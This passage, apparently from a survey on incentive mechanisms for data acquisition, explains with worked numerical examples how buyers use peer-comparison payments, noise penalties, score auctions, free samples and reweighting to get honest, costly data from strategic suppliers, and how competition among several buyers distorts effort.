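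However, a sensor's raw measurement affects only the pay of others, so the sensor neither gains nor loses by reporting it honestly. The same is true of the quality claim that the buyer infers from it. If the buyer knows that one particular sensor is honest, it can compare all the others with that one and no longer needs their raw measurements, which makes honest effort strictly dominant.

### Penalising with noise instead of money

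Kirthevasan Kandasamy of the University of Wisconsin–Madison and his co-authors study models in which suppliers have more ways to cheat. A supplier chooses how many points to collect and can then submit any dataset, including one that depends on what they found. *Mechanism Design for Collaborative Normal Mean Estimation* (Chen, Zhu and Kandasamy, 2023) applies this to a group whose members all want to know the same average and exchange data but no money.

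Suppose 25 laboratories can each take readings with variance 100 at a cost of 0.01 per reading. A laboratory working alone would take 100 readings, and its error and cost would add up to 2. If all 25 took 20 readings each and pooled them, the sum would be 0.4 per laboratory. But if the pool is open to everyone, each laboratory prefers to rely on the others, and in equilibrium they collect only 100 readings between them. Requiring 20 readings for admission doesn't help, because a laboratory can submit 20 invented readings, download the real data and leave the invented readings out of its analysis.

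The scheme that Chen and colleagues propose works in four steps:

1. Each laboratory submits its dataset.
2. For each laboratory, the scheme picks 20 of the others' readings at random and passes them on unchanged.
3. It adds random noise to the other 460 readings before passing them on. The variance of the noise is proportional to the squared gap between the laboratory's own average and the average of the 20 clean readings.
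4. The laboratory learns how much noise the scheme added and weights the data accordingly.

A laboratory that pads a small sample with invented readings tends to submit a less accurate average, so it gets worse data back. In equilibrium, each laboratory collects 20 readings, the ideal number, and submits them honestly. The total of errors and costs is at most twice the minimum, or 0.8 per laboratory in this example. The loss arises because even honest averages differ by chance, so noise is added even when every laboratory is honest. The variance of this noise is on average at least twice that of the readings themselves. Unlike a fine, which would only transfer money, the noise destroys information that somebody paid to collect.

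The loss can be greater when suppliers have different costs. In *Collaborative Mean Estimation Among Heterogeneous Strategic Agents*, by Clinton, Chen and colleagues (2024), participants estimate several quantities, and each may be cheap for one participant to measure and expensive for another. Leaving each quantity to whoever can measure it most cheaply would be efficient, but then there would be no other data to check theirs against. Under the scheme, some high-cost participants are therefore asked to collect more than they otherwise would. With m participants, the total can exceed that of the best voluntary arrangement by a factor of order √m in the worst case, and Clinton and colleagues prove that no other scheme avoids this.

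### A broker with two contributors

Payments nearly eliminate the loss. *Incentivizing Truthful Data Contributions in a Marketplace for Mean Estimation* (Chen, Clinton and Kandasamy, 2025) describes a broker that buys readings from contributors and sells them to several buyers. The broker knows what a reading costs each contributor and how much each buyer values accuracy. It uses this information to choose the prices and the total number of readings, N, that maximize profit. It asks the cheapest contributor for N − 1 readings, the second cheapest for one, and the rest for none.

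After receiving the two datasets, the broker pays contributor i

W·N_i/N + c_i·N_i + d_i·(σ²/N_i + σ²/N_j) − d_i·(gap between the two averages)².

Here N_i is the number of readings requested from contributor i, N_j the number requested from the other contributor, c_i the cost per reading, and W the expected profit of the whole market. The rate d_i is c_i·N_i²/σ². The first two terms are a share of the profit and the cost of the readings, and the third equals an honest contributor's expected penalty. A contributor who submits the wrong number of points gets only the penalty. Buyers' prices depend on the same gap and fall when the datasets disagree, so the broker's receipts always match its payments.

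The stopping rule is the same as before. A contributor with n real readings expects a penalty of d_i·σ²/n for their own noise, and stops when n reaches N_i, where the gain from more data equals its cost. For 25 readings in the four-worker example, d_i is again 1/16.

It is an equilibrium for contributors to collect the requested amounts and report the data honestly. Profit is only c₂ − c₁ lower than if the cheapest contributor collected everything and never lied, which is the extra cost of buying one reading from the second contributor instead of the cheapest. The approximate algorithm for setting prices can reduce profit slightly more. Chen and colleagues prove that no scheme has an equilibrium with higher profit, because at least two contributors must collect data for either to have a reason to be honest.

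The low average loss comes with extreme risk. Suppose N is 100, a reading costs the first contributor 0.01 and the second 0.02, and the variance is again 100. The scheme compares the first contributor's 99 readings, which cost 0.99, with a single reading from the second. The expected penalty is 99, a hundred times the cost of the work, and its standard deviation is 140. Unless the market's profit is large, the contributor owes money about 30% of the time. Chen and colleagues allow negative payments, and suggest splitting the work evenly when several contributors share the lowest cost. Even when costs are unequal, the broker can reduce the first contributor's expected penalty to 9 by spending an extra 0.09 to buy ten readings from the second contributor instead of one.

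One reading is enough only because the buyers want a single number. For larger models, Chen and colleagues expect the second contributor's share to grow with the number of quantities the model must learn.

### Comparing whole distributions

*A Cramér-von Mises Approach to Incentivizing Truthful Data Sharing* (Clinton, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares datasets by more than their averages, using a method based on the Cramér–von Mises test. This standard statistical test from the 1920s checks whether two datasets come from the same distribution. For each data point, it computes the share of each dataset at or below that point, then adds up the squared differences between the two shares.

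If the buyer used this test directly as a penalty, a supplier could sometimes improve the match by adding fake data, as with the average in the coin example. Clinton and colleagues therefore replace one side of the comparison with a forecast. For each supplier, the buyer picks a random point T from the other suppliers' data and finds the share of their remaining data at or below T. The buyer then uses the supplier's submission and a prior that everyone knows to calculate the best possible forecast of that share. The supplier's loss is the squared error of the forecast. If the forecast is 66% and the true share is 70%, the loss is 0.0016.

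Since the buyer makes the best forecast possible from the supplier's real data, changing the data can only make the forecast worse on average. Honesty is therefore an exact equilibrium for any distribution, and more real data strictly reduces the expected loss as long as the data are informative. For text and images, the buyer first uses a neural network to convert each item into a list of numbers, then averages the losses over these numbers.

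A prior over all possible images is hard to write down, so a simpler version replaces the forecast with the share of the supplier's own data at or below T. The buyer can add some of the other suppliers' data when computing this share. In this version, honesty is only an approximate equilibrium. If the buyer adds no data from others and compares a supplier's n points with k points from the other suppliers, cheating can reduce the supplier's expected loss by at most (1/n + 1/k)/4.

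#### What the buyer has to pay

To make suppliers collect data, Clinton and colleagues first find the number of points the buyer would collect if it could do so itself at the same cost. Each of the m suppliers should collect an equal share of these. A supplier receives

(v/m)·(1 − α·loss),

where v is the value of all the data to the buyer. The buyer sets α so that one more honest point beyond the target raises expected pay by exactly its cost.

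For continuous data, the expected loss in the simpler version is exactly (1/n + 1/k)/6, so one more reading reduces it by 1/(6n(n + 1)). With 25 readings per worker, that reduction is 1/3,900, so the buyer must deduct 39 per unit of loss to make the next reading worth 0.01. The 25th reading then raises expected pay by 0.0108 and a 26th by exactly 0.01, so the worker stops at 25.

The scheme also requires α to be at most 1 so that pay is never negative. Each worker's quarter of v must then be at least 39, so the data must be worth at least 156 to the buyer, although collecting them costs 1. The average deduction is 0.35 per worker, so the buyer keeps about 1.4 of the value and the workers receive the rest, almost all of it as rent. The buyer could offer a much smaller fixed sum without changing the incentive, but some honest workers would then owe money.

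Approximate honesty is also a weaker guarantee than it appears. The possible reduction in loss shrinks as datasets grow, but the deduction per unit of loss has to grow roughly with n². In the example, the bound allows a worker to gain up to 0.52 by cheating, twice the cost of all 25 readings. A worker can gain something by taking 23 real readings and adding one absurdly low number and one absurdly high one. These pull the worker's shares towards one half, much as the invented heads and tails did, and the expected loss is exactly that of 25 real readings. The worker saves only 0.02, far below the bound, but the buyer gets two extreme outliers. Clinton and colleagues base their marketplace on the exact version, which rules out such tricks but requires the prior.

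### Experiments with fabricated data

Clinton and colleagues compared their rules with three simpler penalties: the original Cramér–von Mises statistic, the difference between averages, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between the shares of each dataset at or below any given value. In simulated coin tosses, one supplier added fake tosses that either came from a fair coin or matched the frequency of heads in their real data. Each simpler penalty rewarded at least one of these tricks, while the exact version of the new rule penalized both. With normally distributed data, inserting fake points between neighbouring real ones succeeded only against the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic.

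They also tested the simpler version of their rule on real data. One supplier held either 500 or 2,500 questions from SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia articles, and had a small Llama language model write an equal number of fakes in the same style. In another test, the supplier held photographs of flowers and used an image generator to make one fake from each. The other suppliers were always honest. The average losses were:

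| Real data held | New rule, honest | New rule, fakes added | Difference of averages, honest | Difference of averages, fakes added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 questions | 0.0003 | 0.0011 | 0.0043 | 0.0095 |
| 2,500 questions | 0.00003 | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.0069 |
| 1,000 photographs | 0.0002 | 0.0032 | 0.0157 | 0.0896 |

Adding fakes increased the loss under every penalty, including the two not shown here. The tests on real data therefore don't show that the new rule is better than the simpler ones, and the only support for its advantage there is theoretical. Both generators also had only about a billion parameters each, and fakes from a stronger one would presumably be harder to detect.

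The differences are also small in money. For suppliers who already have their data, Clinton and colleagues propose paying each an equal share of a fixed budget, multiplied by one minus the loss. If that share were $1,000, the supplier with 500 questions would be paid about 80 cents less after doubling the dataset with fakes. That is enough to deter a supplier who gains nothing else from the fakes, but not one who would otherwise have to pay people to write 500 more questions.

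### When suppliers fabricate together

Under all these rules, honesty is a supplier's best choice only if the others are honest. Chen and colleagues prove that no rule can do better in the broker's market. If nobody else collects data, a supplier does best to invent the readings, as a sole supplier with no outside check would, so collecting data can't be a dominant strategy. Cai and colleagues could make effort a dominant strategy only because their suppliers report what they measured.

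In the broker's market, two contributors can commit fraud together. If both submit nothing but the number 7, the gap is zero, so the first contributor avoids the expected penalty of 99 and saves the 0.99 that the readings would have cost. The second gains only about 0.04, but the first can easily afford to bribe the second. The buyers pay for the fraud because their prices rise when the datasets agree. Neither contributor wants to deviate while the other submits only 7s, so this is also an equilibrium.

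A milder kind of coordination leaves the participants no worse off. Chen, Zhu and Kandasamy note that all members of their sharing scheme can add the same constant to their data and, because they know the constant, subtract it from their final estimates. If the broker's two contributors added the same constant to their data, their pay would not change, but the buyers would get a biased estimate.

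Comparing whole distributions doesn't solve the problem, because a minority of fabricators can give honest suppliers a reason to fabricate data too. Suppose all the datasets are large and a tenth of the other suppliers' data comes from one popular AI generator. Under the simpler rule, a submission that is nine tenths real and one tenth from that generator matches the others better than one that is entirely real. The experiments didn't test this, since only one supplier ever cheated.

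The remedy, as with trusted checks and the honest sensor, is to compare every supplier only with data the buyer knows to be genuine. In the four-worker example, the buyer could take 25 readings of its own. An honest worker would then expect a penalty of 0.5, and collecting 25 real readings would again be a dominant strategy. The buyer's readings would also improve its estimate, so the money would not be wasted if the buyer could measure as cheaply as the workers. If the buyer took only one reading, the incentive would be the same on average, but an honest worker would expect a penalty of 6.5 for work that costs 0.25.

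## Choosing among suppliers whose data quality is private

A buyer often has to find a good supplier before it can motivate that supplier to work. Some sellers have more precise data than others, and usually only the seller knows how precise its data is. Peer comparison works badly when the buyer guesses wrong about whose data is precise. *Buying Data of Unknown Quality*, by Yuchen Hu, Martin Wainwright and Stephen Bates, studies only the choice of seller, leaving out effort. Each seller's samples have a fixed variance and a fixed cost, and the buyer wants the best deal.

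### The price of a unit of information

A buyer who pays p for a sample with variance V pays p × V for each unit of precision. Hu and colleagues use this product as the seller's score. A unit of precision is worth the same from any seller, so the buyer should buy only from the seller with the lowest score.

Suppose the buyer wants to minimize 100 times its estimation error plus its payments, and three sellers compete:

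| Seller | Cost per sample | Variance | Score at cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| C | 2 | 5 | 10 |

B has the most precise data, but A provides precision at the lowest cost. If the buyer knew A's cost, it would pay A 1 per sample and keep buying until another sample would reduce the weighted error by less than 1. It would stop at 20 samples, with a weighted error of 100 × 4/20 = 20 and payments of 20. The ideal cost is therefore 20 + 20 = 40.

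If the buyer knows the variances but not the costs, each seller names a price per sample and the buyer computes the scores. A wins with the lowest score, but the runner-up's score of 6 sets the price. A gets 6/4 = 1.50 per sample, which makes its precision as expensive as B's. The buyer chooses the best quantity at that price, about 16.3 samples. It pays 24.5 and has a weighted error of 24.5, for a total of 49.

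A has no reason to overstate its cost, because any bid below 1.50 wins and is paid 1.50, and any bid above 1.50 loses. B could win by bidding below 2, but it would be paid 2 for samples that cost it 3. Bidding the true cost is therefore a dominant strategy.

In general, if the buyer puts weight β on the error and the runner-up's score is s₂, the buyer's total is 2√(βs₂), the same as if it bought from the runner-up at cost. Of the 9 units above the ideal, A keeps about 8.2 as rent, and the other 0.8 is lost because the higher price makes the buyer buy too little. Closer competition shrinks both amounts. If B could produce a sample for 2.20 instead of 3, the buyer's total would fall to 42.

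### What a false claim earns

If only the sellers know their variances, the buyer has to ask for them. The price per sample is then the runner-up's score divided by the winner's claimed variance, and the number of samples is proportional to that variance. The claimed variance therefore cancels out of the total payment, so A receives 24.5 whatever it claims. Its claim only determines how much data it must deliver.

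When A claims a variance of 2, it delivers half as many samples (8.2) and doubles its profit from 8.2 to 16.3. The buyer believes its weighted error is 24.5, but it is actually 49, and the total cost is 73.5.

False claims can also make the wrong seller win. Suppose A and B are honest and C claims a variance of 1 instead of 5. C's score falls from 10 to 2, so it wins and collects 20 for five samples that cost it 10. The buyer's weighted error is then 100, so its payment and weighted error total 120, three times the ideal.

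A buyer who could observe the true variance after delivery could solve this easily by refusing to pay when the data are noisier than the seller claimed. A seller who understated the noise would earn nothing, and one who overstated it would have to deliver extra samples for the same money. Hu and colleagues prove that reporting both cost and variance truthfully is then a dominant strategy. But the buyer can only estimate the variance from the delivered samples.

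### A lenient test on the delivered data

Cancelling the payment whenever the delivered samples have a higher variance than the seller claimed is too strict. With 16 normally distributed samples, an honest seller passes this test only about 55% of the time. Seller A spends 16.3 on the data before the test and needs to pass at least two thirds of the time to break even, so it would expect to lose 2.9 and wouldn't take part.

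Hu and colleagues therefore recommend a lenient test, which cancels the payment only if the data strongly contradict the claim. One version allows enough margin for an honest seller to pass 95% of the time. With normal errors, and with sample sizes rounded for the test, A's choices look like this:

| Claimed variance | Samples delivered | Profit without a test | Chance of passing | Expected profit with the test |
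|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 22.5 | 51% | 10.5 |
| 2 | 8.2 | 16.3 | 57% | 5.9 |
| 3 | 12.2 | 12.2 | 81% | 7.5 |
| 3.5 | 14.3 | 10.2 | 89% | 7.6 |
| 4 (true) | 16.3 | 8.2 | 95% | 6.9 |

Claiming 2 no longer benefits the seller, and claiming around 3.5 is only slightly better than telling the truth. However, the first row shows a weakness of small purchases. A seller who claims near-perfect data has to deliver only two samples, from which the buyer can learn almost nothing about variance. The theory excludes such claims by assuming that the buyer knows the range of possible variances and rejects any claim outside it. In this example, the buyer would have to reject claims well below 2.

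Larger purchases mostly remove the problem. If the buyer puts a weight of 10,000 on its error instead of 100, an honest A delivers 163 samples and expects a profit of about 69. Claiming 3.5 now cuts that profit to about 24, because A would fail the test almost a third of the time. If A claimed 0.5, it would deliver 20 samples and practically never pass. A's best claim is about 4.1, slightly worse than its true quality, because the lower risk of failing the test is worth more than the cost of the few extra samples.

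The general theorem has the same form. Each seller has a nearly honest strategy: it claims slightly more noise than it has and raises its price a little to cover the remaining risk of failing. No other strategy earns much more, whatever the other sellers do. If the variance estimate behaves as it does for normal data, the distortions and the possible gain from deviating shrink at least as fast as √(log N/N), where N is the number of samples. Going from 100 samples to 10,000 reduces this bound to about a seventh. As N grows, the buyer's total approaches what it would pay if it knew every variance, though the winner still keeps its rent.

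Hu and colleagues also simulated a market for image labels, using real human labels from the CIFAR-10H dataset. A buyer wants to know how often a classifier agrees with people, and ten sellers offer several labels per image. The buyer can count the labels but can't tell whether they are independent, since a seller may reuse labels or hire raters who make the same mistakes. Without a test, the seller under study did best by exaggerating the number of independent labels as much as possible. It did best by understating the number very slightly under the lenient test and much more under the strict test.

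All this assumes that the delivered samples are genuine. A seller who moves every reading halfway towards the average of its own data leaves that average unchanged but cuts the visible variance to a quarter. The test also misses an error that all of a seller's samples share, because such an error shifts them together without widening their spread.

### Free samples as a signal

A buyer may prefer to learn about data quality before picking a seller, for example through a small trial. In *Signaling in Data Markets via Free Samples*, Ananthakrishnan, Fallah and Jordan (2026) study when sellers will offer free samples. Sellers in their model decide how many to offer before they know how good their data will be for a particular buyer. A seller of medical images, for instance, may not yet know which disease the next buyer will study. This differs from the usual account of signalling, in which sellers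 who already know they are good pay for a signal that bad sellers won't copy.

When a buyer arrives, each seller learns its cost and quality and hands over the promised number of samples, which the buyer may use only to judge quality. The buyer estimates each seller's variance and buys from the seller with the lowest product of expected variance and cost. This cost includes an allowance for the rent that the buyer must leave to cheaper sellers.

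Suppose a seller's variance is either 4 or 100, with equal odds. Without free samples, the buyer expects a variance of 52. If the seller gives away five samples and the sample variance is 4, the buyer becomes 99% sure that the seller's true variance is 4, and the expected variance falls to about 5. The seller is then far more likely to win.

The free samples cost the seller nothing to make in this model, but revealing its quality can still reduce its sales. A buyer who expects precise data needs less of it, and orders an amount proportional to the square root of the expected variance. If a good seller would have won anyway, giving samples cuts its order by more than two thirds. If the seller is bad, the buyer's expected variance rises to nearly 100, and the seller wins only if its cost is about half that of an otherwise similar rival who gave no samples.

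These two risks can outweigh the advantage of standing out. Ananthakrishnan, Fallah and Jordan prove that for any number of sellers, there are markets in which giving no free samples is an equilibrium. Their proof uses markets where most sellers are good and the bad ones are far worse. In these markets, giving a free sample raises a good seller's chance of winning only slightly, but the buyer orders much less from it once they stop worrying about bad data.

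With enough sellers, the result reverses for any fixed gap in quality, and every seller gives away the maximum number of free samples allowed. In the example, two free samples can't bring the expected variance below 20 even if they are identical, while five can bring it down to 4.2. With many rivals, at least one will probably have a low cost and an expected variance near 4.2, so a seller who offers fewer samples almost never wins. Strong competition therefore does separate good sellers from bad ones, but only because all of them committed to the same trial beforehand.

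Ten sellers may be enough to count as "many." In simulations that allowed up to five free samples, giving all five was the only equilibrium with ten sellers, at every quality gap tested. With five sellers, giving none and giving two were both equilibria when the standard deviation for bad data was 140 to 250 times that for good data. These results assume that free samples come from the same source as the purchased data. A vendor who puts its best people on the trial and cheaper ones on the main order would break that assumption.

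### When the cost depends on the data

The auction and the free samples assume that a seller's cost is unrelated to what its data contain. This is often wrong when the suppliers are people reporting about themselves. *Optimal Data Acquisition for Statistical Estimation* (Chen, Immorlica and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a health authority that wants to know a population's average weight. People who are overweight may want more money to step on a scale, so a buyer who takes the cheapest data would then get an average that is too low.

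Suppose a buyer wants to estimate the average weight of a population. Half the people would report their weight for nothing, a quarter would want 4 and a quarter would want 8, and the average weights of these groups are 70, 80 and 100 kg. The true average is 80 kg. If the buyer offers everyone 7, only the first two groups accept, and their average is 73.3 kg. Asking more people at the same price makes the estimate more stable but doesn't reduce this bias. Roth and Schoenebeck (2012) point out in *Conducting Truthful Surveys, Cheaply* that any fixed price below the highest cost has this problem. Offering everyone 8 would remove the bias, but the buyer may not be able to afford it.

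The solution is to buy from expensive people only some of the time and give their data more weight. With a budget of 7 per person, Chen, Immorlica and colleagues let people choose between two offers:

- a certain weighing, for 7.20;
- a weighing with probability 4/5, for 8.

Someone with a cost of 0 prefers the first offer. Someone with a cost of 8 would lose money on it, so they take the second. Someone with a cost of 4 expects to gain 3.20 from either, and the buyer can assume they take the first. The buyer spends an average of exactly 7 per person. It multiplies each weight from the second group by 5/4 to make up for the fifth of the group that it didn't weigh. It then divides the total by the number of people it approached, and the estimate is 80 kg on average.

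This correction, called the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, works whatever the relation between cost and weight, because the buyer knows how likely it was to buy each data point. The buyer can get the same result with random prices by asking people their cost and then offering 8 with probability 4/5 and 4 otherwise. The stated cost only determines which of these prices the person accepts, so nobody gains by misstating it. Roth and Schoenebeck prove that essentially every truthful purchasing rule of this kind is equivalent to some set of random take-it-or-leave-it prices.

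Reweighting removes the bias but adds noise. If the buyer bought expensive people's data only a tenth of the time, each person chosen would count ten times, and the estimate would depend heavily on who was chosen. Doubling the chance of buying someone's data halves the largest part of the noise it adds but doubles the expected spending on that person. On a small budget, the best compromise is a purchase probability inversely proportional to the square root of the cost, again with an allowance for rent. On a larger budget, the buyer uses the same probability for everyone below some cost and applies the square-root rule only to the rest. Because the buyer doesn't know how cost and data are related, these rules minimize the variance for the least favourable relation.

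But the buyer must know how costs are distributed. *Prior-free Data Acquisition for Accurate Statistical Estimation* (Chen and Zheng, 2018) removes this requirement when people arrive in random order. The buyer sets each person's offer using the costs that earlier people stated, and the variance stays within a constant factor of the best possible. The buyer can also accept a small bias in return for less noise if that shortens the confidence interval.

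In all three papers, people can refuse to supply their data but can't falsify them, as with a reading on a scale. Asking people for their costs can also reveal their data. If people with an illness charge more for their medical records, the price someone names is evidence about their health even if the buyer never buys the records. *Buying Private Data without Verification* (2014) describes an impossibility result for buyers who must compensate people for this loss of privacy. It also describes later attempts to get around that result, for instance by assuming that everyone knows which answer is more sensitive.

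### When effort can also improve hidden quality

Real suppliers usually differ in ability and can also choose how carefully to work. Suppose seller A could check each sample, which would raise its cost per sample from 1 to 1.50 and cut the variance from 4 to 2. If the buyer could observe the true variance of delivered data, the score auction would still work. A would still receive 24.5 but would need only 8.2 checked samples instead of 16.3 unchecked ones. Its total cost would fall from 16.3 to 12.2, so it would choose to check. If the buyer had only a noisy test, A might promise a variance of 2 and then skip the checking. A would have the same incentive to do this as to exaggerate a fixed quality, and a large purchase deters it in the same way.

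This argument works only if carelessness widens the spread of a seller's own data. If a careless seller instead produces biased data, or copies labels from one AI model, the buyer needs someone else's data for comparison, but the score auction buys everything from one seller. The buyer could order a few samples from the runner-up, much as the broker in the market for mean estimation does, but that broker knows every contributor's costs and assumes that all readings are equally noisy. Here the buyer would also have to work out whose data caused a disagreement, and the runner-up might want to discredit the winner after losing the job to it.

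More is known about a single supplier. *Delegating Data Collection in Decentralized Machine Learning* covers a buyer who doesn't know how accurate a model can get. In the earlier case, the supplier collects n examples at $1 each for a model with accuracy 0.9 − 10/n, and each percentage point is worth $100 to the buyer. Suppose now that the task is equally likely to be easy, with an accuracy ceiling of 90%, or hard, with a ceiling of 85%. Only the supplier knows which, but the buyer can measure the finished model's accuracy exactly.

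The buyer would like 316 examples whether the task is hard or easy. That many examples give an accuracy of 81.8% on a hard task, but the supplier can reach the same accuracy on an easy task with about 122, so it would claim the task was hard and keep $194. The buyer's best option is to offer $236 for an accuracy of 80.8% and $444 for 86.8%. The supplier then collects only 236 examples when the task is hard, and earns a rent of $128 when it is easy. The buyer accepts a worse model on hard tasks because this makes it less profitable for the supplier to pretend that an easy task is hard.

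If the test is also noisy, so that effort and the ceiling are both hidden, the 63% guarantee for linear contracts still holds, provided examples are cheap enough. Economists have found similar distortions in contracts for research. *Designing Incentives for Heterogeneous Researchers* (Yoder, 2022) shows how a funder who doesn't know a researcher's costs has to distort the experiments it pays for. *Contracting with heterogeneous researchers* (Wang, 2025) extends this to more complicated questions and finds that a funder who sees the result but not the experiment can do equally well only under an extra condition. *Contracting for Information* (2026) adds a hidden investment that changes the researcher's later costs, but lets pay depend on which experiment the researcher runs. A data buyer can't set pay this way if it can't see how carefully a supplier worked.

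None of these papers gives a payment rule for competing suppliers who each have a private noise curve, choose an effort level the buyer cannot observe, and produce data the buyer can check only against the other suppliers' data.

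## Several buyers for data that can be copied

So far, each supplier has sold to only one buyer. But data is non-rival. Many buyers can use the same data at once because copying it costs almost nothing. Jones and Tonetti (2020) give the example of medical records in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*. A worker who has made a careful measurement will want to sell it to every buyer willing to pay.

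If one buyer pays a bonus for accuracy, the workers take more care, and every other buyer of the same data benefits. Under the peer-comparison payment, the workers put in too much effort. One might expect too little, because each buyer would like the others to pay for that care.

### Several buyers, one set of workers

*Competitive Statistical Estimation with Strategic Data Sources*, by Tyler Westenbroek, Roy Dong, Lillian Ratliff and Shankar Sastry, extends Cai and colleagues' model to several buyers. The buyers simultaneously offer every worker peer-comparison payments, each with its own fixed sum and penalty rate. Each worker then chooses one level of effort, sends the same report to all the buyers and collects all the payments. A worker's total expected pay must cover the cost of the effort, and no buyer's expected payment may be negative.

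Suppose M identical buyers each average the reports of the same N workers, whose noise curve is 1/e. If a worker's penalty rates from all the buyers add up to D, the expected penalties for the worker's own noise add up to D/e. The worker minimises D/e + e by choosing effort √D. This is a dominant strategy, as it is with one buyer. Only the sum of the rates matters, so a rate of 3/16 from one buyer has the same effect as 3/32 from each of two.

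The fixed sums determine how much each buyer pays. If they added up to more than the cost of a worker's effort plus the expected penalties, some buyer could reduce its fixed sum without losing the worker. In equilibrium, each worker's total expected pay therefore equals the cost of the effort, and each buyer pays whatever part of that cost the others don't.

To see what rate a buyer will choose, let R be the sum of its rivals' penalty rates for each worker, and suppose one worker's variance falls by a small amount. Per unit of variance, the buyer gains in three ways:

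- Its own estimation error falls by 1/N².
- The rivals' expected penalties for this worker fall by R. The rivals' fixed sums haven't changed, so they now pay the worker more, and the buyer can pay that much less.
- The rivals also use this worker's report when they judge the other N − 1 workers. Their expected penalties for each of those workers fall by R/(N − 1)², or R/(N − 1) altogether, and the buyer saves this amount too.

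The buyer therefore wants the total penalty rate to be

D = 1/N² + R + R/(N − 1).

The rivals already provide R, so the buyer's own rate is

d = 1/N² + R/(N − 1).

Since the buyers are identical, R = (M − 1)d, which gives

d = (1/N²) · (N − 1)/(N − M).

The buyers' total error plus the workers' total effort would be lowest if each buyer offered a rate of 1/N². The incentives are therefore too strong by a factor of (N − 1)/(N − M). If there are at least as many buyers as workers, no positive rate solves the equation, so there is no equilibrium.

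*Competitive Statistical Estimation with Strategic Data Sources* proves that, for any separable estimators and any noise curves that meet Cai and colleagues' assumptions, a market with no limit on effort has either infinitely many equilibria or none. All the equilibria have the same penalty rates and efforts, and differ only in the fixed sums. Whether equilibria exist depends on how much weight each report has in the comparisons, not on how much the buyers value accuracy.

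### Two, three and four buyers

In the four-worker example, the results are:

| Buyers | Penalty rate from each buyer | Effort per worker | Best effort per worker | Errors plus effort | Lowest possible total | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.063 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.094 | 0.433 | 0.354 | 2.89 | 2.83 | 2% |
| 3 | 0.188 | 0.75 | 0.433 | 4 | 3.46 | 15% |
| 4 | no equilibrium | – | 0.5 | – | 4 | – |

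The best level of effort rises with the number of buyers because more buyers benefit from each report. With two buyers, the actual effort is only slightly too high. With three, it is much too high, and with four, the rates never settle.

Suppose there are two buyers, and both start at the ideal rate of 1/16. The first buyer raises its rate to 1/12 because more accurate data would reduce the rival's penalties for all four workers. The rival now has more reason to do the same and raises its rate to 13/144, or about 0.090. Each further increase is smaller, and both rates approach 3/32. With four buyers, the increases don't shrink, because each buyer wants to offer 1/16 more than the average rate of the other three.

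*Competitive Statistical Estimation with Strategic Data Sources* proves that when workers' effort has an upper limit, as it does in practice, there are always infinitely many equilibria, which may differ in their penalty rates and efforts. Suppose each worker in the example can put in at most 1 unit. Four buyers then raise their rates until every worker reaches that limit, which happens when the rates add up to 1. The buyers might each offer 0.25, or they might offer 0.29, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.21. In both cases, the total of errors and effort is 5, which is 25% above the minimum.

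#### Larger markets

Averaging works much better when there are many workers. With 100 workers and three buyers, the incentives are only 2% too strong and effort is 1% too high, so the loss is negligible.

Regression needs more workers, because each worker's pay depends more heavily on a few others. If the buyers fit a model with p coefficients and every report matters equally, the incentives are too strong by a factor of (N − p)/(N − Mp). If three buyers each fit 30 coefficients to the same 100 reports, that factor is 7. With the noise curve 1/e, effort is then 2.6 times the ideal level, and the total of errors and effort is 51% above the minimum. With a fourth buyer, the market would have no equilibrium. Even two buyers have no equilibrium if they fit a straight line to the reports in the four-worker example, which has two workers at each end.

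Westenbroek and colleagues illustrated a collapse of this kind in their 2017 paper with an example in which two firms each fit a line to two workers' reports. One worker measures at 1, and the other's position moves from −1 towards 1. The market is perfectly efficient when the workers are at opposite ends, and the loss grows without limit as they come together. However, when a firm leaves out one report, the remaining report doesn't determine a line, so the paper's formula chooses the smallest coefficients that fit it. When the workers are at opposite ends, the formula predicts zero for the missing report, whatever the remaining one is. So in the efficient case, the firms compare each report with zero instead of with the other worker's data.

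### Why effort is too high

Two of the three gains in the derivation involve rivals' payments, but only the last causes the excess. The excess arises because each worker's report also affects what rivals pay the other workers. If rivals' penalties depended only on each worker's own noise, every buyer would add 1/N² to the rates already on offer, and the sum would be exactly right.

Effort is too high mainly because buyers ignore that better data raises their rivals' bills. Westenbroek and colleagues suggest instead that buyers improve their own estimates without considering the harm to competitors. This can't be the main reason, because the buyers in the table don't mind if their rivals have accurate estimates.

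*Common Agency* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1986), a paper on contract theory, helps explain this. It studies several employers who separately try to influence one worker, and shows that they get the worker to take the efficient action if and only if, by colluding, they could get that action at the lowest possible cost. Data buyers could do so by acting as a single buyer and using the peer-comparison payment. The result no longer holds with several workers, because each worker's pay then depends on the other workers.

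A buyer can remove this link by comparing each report with a trusted answer instead of with the other workers' reports. If all the buyers in the example do this, each offers a rate of 1/16, and the workers put in the ideal effort even when there are four buyers. However, the buyers have to find enough trusted answers, and they still have to settle who pays the workers.

#### Ordinary free-riding

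The usual worry about shared goods is that everyone waits for someone else to pay. This would happen in the four-worker example if the buyers could see effort and pay for it directly. Each buyer would contribute only while another unit of effort reduced its own error by more than one unit, which stops at an effort of 0.25 per worker, however many buyers there are.

With two buyers, the errors and effort would then add up to 3, which is 6% above the minimum, compared with 2% under peer comparison. Hidden effort normally makes things harder for a buyer, but here it reduces the loss. With three buyers, the total is 4 in both cases, because an effort of 0.25 is too low by the same factor as 0.75 is too high.

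### Who pays the workers?

With two buyers, each worker's effort costs 0.433, and each buyer expects to deduct a penalty of 0.289 per worker. The two fixed sums offered to a worker must therefore add up to about 1.01, and neither can be below 0.289. Any split that meets these conditions is an equilibrium.

If the buyers split the payments equally, each has a total cost of 1.44, including its estimation error, compared with 2 for a buyer alone in the market. But it is also an equilibrium for one buyer to pay everything. That buyer's total cost is then 2.31, so it would have been better off alone, while the other gets the same data for free and bears only its estimation error of 0.58. The paying buyer can't improve its position by offering less, because the workers would then refuse to take part.

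By contrast, *On the private provision of public goods* proves that, under very weak assumptions, voluntary payment for a shared good has a unique equilibrium. Contributors in that model have limited wealth, and a large enough redistribution of it changes who contributes. Each data buyer here considers only the sum of its payment and its error, so moving part of the bill from one buyer to another doesn't change what either wants to do next.

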